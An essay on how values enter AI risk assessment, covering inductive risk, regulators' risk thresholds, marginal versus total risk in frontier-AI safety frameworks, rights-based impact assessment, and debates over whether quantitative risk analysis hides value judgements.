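In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that values affect the decision to accept a factual claim. Evidence never proves a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

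A company deciding whether to release a model faces the same problem. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $L$ the cost of releasing a dangerous model and $M$ the cost of withholding a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected cost if

$$pL < (1-p)M \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{M}{M+L}$$

Suppose that withholding a safe model would cost a company $10 million. If releasing a dangerous one would cost $1 billion, the company should release the model only if $p$, the probability that it is dangerous, is below about 1%. If releasing a dangerous one would cost $40 million, the limit is 20%. A 5% probability of danger is therefore low enough to call the model safe in the second case, but not in the first.

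Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide, without accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. His example was a polio vaccine that a doctor might give to a child and a vet to a monkey. No single verdict on whether the vaccine is safe could suit both, but they could use the same probability. Likewise, an AI assessor could report the 5% and let the company or the regulator weigh the consequences.

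Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which also requires enough evidence. Jeffrey could answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas made a stronger case in 2000 by looking at the decisions scientists make long before they calculate a probability. In studies of the chemical dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Classifying a borderline slide as cancerous or benign risks exaggerating or understating the danger.

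AI testers make similar decisions. If 20 of a model's 1,000 test answers are clearly dangerous and another 60 are borderline, its failure rate is 2% or 8%, depending on how the testers classify the borderline ones. Any probability based on this rate also depends on that decision. Jeffrey's defenders could reply that the testers should report both rates. This works for one decision, but ten decisions with two options each would produce 1,024 results. The testers can still report the decisions that matter most, including this one if the company's limit is a 5% failure rate.

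Douglas accepts that values may affect how much evidence to demand, but not that they may serve as evidence. On this view, a company may ask for stronger proof of safety because a mistake would kill people, but its wish to release the model is not a valid reason to classify borderline answers as harmless. Outsiders often can't tell which motive is at work, so testers should decide how to classify borderline answers before they see any.

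### How regulators set risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the level above which a risk is unacceptable. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

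The limit therefore applies to each type of failure. The assumption that an aircraft could have a hundred types was arbitrary. The ethical judgement was that the existing accident rate was acceptable for new designs.

A government could set limits for AI in the same way. Suppose it accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI accident that kills at least 1,000 people. With 20 leading models and ten possible routes to such an accident for each, the limit for each route would be 1 in 2 million a year. If the number of models doubled, that limit would have to halve. But the aviation regulators had decades of accidents to start from, and aircraft engineers can test parts separately. Nobody could currently show that an AI model meets a limit of 1 in 2 million. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in discussions linked to the AI Action Summit stressed this kind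 of difficulty.

British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. By these limits, the dam's risk is unacceptable. The prescription system's risk is broadly acceptable for the average patient, but falls between the two limits for patients with kidney disease.

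Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which in Britain means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose checking every patient's kidney function would cost $30 million a year and prevent six deaths, or $5 million per death. If the government values preventing a death at $3 million, the check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. ALARP would probably still require it, because $5 million isn't grossly more than $3 million. The government has to choose both the value of preventing a death and how high a ratio of cost to benefit counts as grossly disproportionate.

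Some risk limits reflect a dislike of large accidents. Under the Dutch guideline for chemical plants, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The guideline allows an accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years, so one that kills 10,000 would have to happen less than once in 100 billion years, which no assessment could demonstrate.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template for AI in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Somebody still has to choose X, Y, the time period, the baseline, and whether to limit the risk to each individual or to society as a whole.

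The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that governments and the public should make these choices, because companies should not dictate how much risk society takes. It suggests surveying the people affected or inferring their preferences from the risks they already take. The second method could be misleading, because people accept more risk when they choose it, and few have chosen to be exposed to the risk of an AI catastrophe. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones.

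Touzet and colleagues also leave the acceptable level of risk to policymakers, and suggest that regulators compare developers' estimates with that level. They found that all five of the older industries they studied combine probabilities with deterministic rules, which prohibit certain events whatever their probability, such as a single failure causing a loss of life. Developers can't yet give such guarantees for AI models, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough.

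Companies release models without saying how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer at 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer promises to reduce risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, and defends its vagueness by noting that the science is still developing. The paper rightly notes that the developer will operate with some tolerance anyway and could state it.

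### Total risk and added risk

A threshold can limit a model's total risk or only the risk it adds to a baseline, often called marginal risk. Using marginal risk makes sense when deciding about one model. For example, withholding a model because it explains something in every chemistry textbook protects nobody. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) add in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that differences in risk are usually easier to measure than totals. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

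The result of a risk assessment depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes the AI models already available. Murray and colleagues note that scenarios where humans lose control of AI have no baseline without AI.

Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks were comparing their models with competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues object that a company often can't tell how good a rival's safeguards are. They add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator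 to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. Some risks also grow with the number of users. If a company with 100 million users drops a safeguard against harmful health advice because a rival with 10 million users lacks it, the number of people exposed rises from 10 million to 110 million.

In a forum discussion of the post *marginal risk is bs*, a commenter gives an example of how added risk can mislead. In the example, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the world's fate, and it has a 10% chance of being safe.

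| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Each of the three developers can correctly say that withdrawing would lower the risk by only 2.9 points, so a rule that allowed every developer to add up to five points would allow all three to continue. The Shapley value, which averages the risk each developer adds over every order in which they could enter, assigns each of them about 30 points. The 2.9 figure measures the effect of one developer withdrawing alone, so it is the wrong figure for a government that could stop all three.

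Anthropic used a similar argument to justify changing its policy in 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the total risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. It now argues that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

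Anthropic's new risk reports must cover both total and added risk. This is a useful safeguard, because a company that published only the added risk could hide a growing total. If a decision to proceed depends partly on added risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

A company can also stay under a limit on added risk by moving at the same speed in smaller increments, as *marginal risk is bs* points out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify each new open-weight model by comparing it with the developer's last one. Limiting the increase per year instead of per release would remove this loophole, though the total could still grow every year.

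### Harms without a common scale

Some harms, such as discrimination, are harder to count than deaths or dollars. Suppose that 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for jobs through an AI recruitment tool, which invites 20% of the men and 15% of the women to an interview. At the men's rate, another 250 women would have had interviews, and if one interview in ten leads to a job, 25 of them would have been hired. An assessor could multiply the 25 jobs by a salary and compare the total with the employer's savings. If the savings were larger, the tool would be acceptable by this calculation, but discrimination wrongs the women whether or not the employer gains more than they lose.

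Privacy raises a similar problem. If the tool reads applicants' private messages and the employer never leaks or misuses them, the expected financial loss is close to zero, but the applicants have still lost control over who reads their messages.

A fundamental rights impact assessment instead judges such harms using the reasoning of human rights law. The assessor identifies the right at stake and asks whether the system interferes with it, whether the purpose is legitimate, whether a less harmful method would achieve that purpose, and whether the remaining interference is proportionate. For some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, no purpose can justify interference. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to do a fundamental rights impact assessment before using certain high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, who it could affect and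 how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

For the recruitment tool, the assessor would ask why women do worse. If the tool penalises career breaks and would work almost as well without the penalty, the employer should change it, regardless of any savings from leaving it alone. Unlike a probability calculation, which adds up gains and losses across people, a rights assessment limits what some people may suffer for the benefit of others.

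Numbers are still useful as evidence. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold that American agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough sign of discrimination. A second team could reproduce this figure but might still disagree about whether the interference is proportionate, and no observation would prove either team wrong. A court could overrule one of them, which would hold the assessor to account without testing the judgement scientifically.

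Rights assessments also rely on consulting the people affected, who may know of harms that the assessor has missed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that methods for doing this systematically remain limited or little used, and that the guidance does not specify which dimensions to assess.

The Oxford initiative says that damage to fundamental rights seems "inherently qualitative". It proposes describing a few representative scenarios and assigning a system to a tier according to how much of a scenario has come true. For recruitment, the lowest tier might be one employer wrongly rejecting women, and the highest might be most large employers using the same tool, so that the women it rejects can hardly find work anywhere. The initiative also sees no clear way to weigh a benefit such as a rise in national income against the lives that a terrorist attack using AI might take.

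### Do numbers hide value judgements or expose them?

Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, thinks risk analysis is often a pretence. He was writing about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but his argument also applies to AI. A risk analysis needs a measure of suffering, a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. He argues that no objective measure of suffering exists, that, judging by history, we miss many of the most important outcomes, and that probabilities for unprecedented events are "pure fiction". In his view, an analyst can therefore adjust all three inputs to get any result, and the tables and formulas make it look rigorous enough to silence critics.

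The two invented systems partly support him. A company selling the dam controller could publish only the expected deaths and call the controller no worse than the prescription software, while an opponent could publish only the years of life lost and call it eight times as bad, and both calculations would be correct.

Howard also describes an "apocalypse fallacy", in which an imaginable catastrophe is so bad that it outweighs everything else, however unlikely. If an AI system has a 1 in a billion chance each year of killing all eight billion people, it causes eight expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than the dam. At 1 in a million, it causes 8,000. No evidence available today could distinguish these two probabilities, so the analyst's guess would decide the comparison with the dam.

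Paté-Cornell takes nearly the opposite view of numbers, arguing that qualitative assessments often mix facts with the feelings and preferences of experts and decision makers. If an expert calls a risk "serious", readers can't tell whether he thinks it is likely, thinks it would be terrible or dislikes the project. A quantitative analysis should estimate the probabilities and losses before bringing in the decision maker's preferences. A reader who dislikes the decision can then see whether to dispute the facts or the values.

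Her study of anaesthesia is evidence against Howard's claim that the conclusions come before the analysis. The study began because hospitals worried most about anaesthetists who abused drugs or alcohol, but it found that such abuse contributed little to patients' risk, and that ordinary distraction and incompetence mattered more. It estimated that recertifying practitioners would cut the risk of a severe accident by 23 to 29%, and better supervision of trainees by 14%.

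But severe anaesthesia accidents happened about once in 10,000 operations, so the analysts had statistics on their overall rate and triggers. Howard accepts estimates based on plentiful data, such as the risk of a short drive, so the study doesn't answer his objection to probabilities for events that have never happened. Paté-Cornell also concedes that experts can be biased and may try to shape the information to fit their preferences, which can bring those preferences back into the supposedly factual part of the assessment.

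Howard still wants people to consider the consequences and "weigh the odds" as best they can, and he sees value in the obligation to be thorough and objective. A weakness of his alternative is that its probability judgements can be vague. He says the chance of a pandemic from the virus experiments is low, but "low" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, so a critic would not know which to dispute.

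An assessor can guard against the abuse he describes by choosing the units, period and baseline before calculating, and then showing how other reasonable choices would change the result. If she published the whole table for the dam and the prescription software, the townspeople could quote the second row even if the company quoted only the first.
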